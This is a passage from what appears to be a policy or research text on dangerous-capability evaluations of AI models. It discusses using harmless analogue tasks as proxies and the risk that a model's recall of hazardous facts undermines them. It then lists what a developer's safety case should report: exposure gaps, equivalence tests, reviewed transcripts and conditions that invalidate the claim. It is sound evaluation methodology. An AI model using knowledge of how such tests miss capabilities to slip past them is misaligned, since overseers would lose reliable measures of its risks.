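This design works because the danger in these tasks comes from a part that the researchers can change, such as a malicious instruction or a missing permission. They can also run the risky version safely, with fake passwords in an isolated container, and where that is possible, a tester hardly needs a stand-in. In biology and chemistry, the danger usually lies in the material and the procedure. If a tester replaces those, the model will have read different things about the new task. Capability twins are therefore most useful in computer security and least available for the hazards that depend most on recalled facts.

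### What a safety case should state

A developer who relies on a failed analogue should give reviewers enough information to judge whether recall could overturn the conclusion:

- the skills that the analogue and the target share, the steps of the target that the analogue leaves out, and a threshold set before the test
- how well the training data cover each task, how the developer searched, and what it filtered out at which stages
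- the exposure gap on harmless pairs, measured on the same model with the same tools and reasoning limit, with an upper bound as well as an average
- the number of attempts, any reference text or fine-tuning the model received, and the scoring of refusals and cut-off answers
- the result of a secured knowledge test, who ran it, and how often it would miss knowledge that the model has
- the estimated probability that the model can do the target, with the recall route included

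For the last item, Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and combine them in a network of linked probabilities, as analysts have done for some NASA spacecraft. The claim about recall would then have its own probability, which a reviewer could dispute, instead of being included in a general claim that the proxy is adequate.

A developer who wants to argue that the exposure gap is too small to matter needs more than a statistically nonsignificant result, because a small experiment can easily miss a large gap. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers first state how large an effect they would tolerate and then have to show that the true effect lies within that limit. They also want researchers to register their plans in advance with a government AI institute, in a secure system, which would make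 it harder to pick a convenient limit or analogue afterwards.

Independent reviewers should see transcripts of individual runs as well as scores. Goemans and colleagues propose this kind of review to check whether the tester elicited the model's best performance. Transcripts would also help reviewers judge whether memorization could change the result. A model that reasons well but gets a fact about the harmless material wrong might know the corresponding fact about the hazardous material. If the model has all the facts it needs and still confuses the order of the steps, memorization is less likely to help it succeed at the hazardous task.

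The safety case should also list the changes that would invalidate the claim. If the claim depends on the model not knowing something, these include connecting the model to a search engine and any further training on text about the hazard. Goemans and colleagues ask for a written procedure for revising a safety case when circumstances change.
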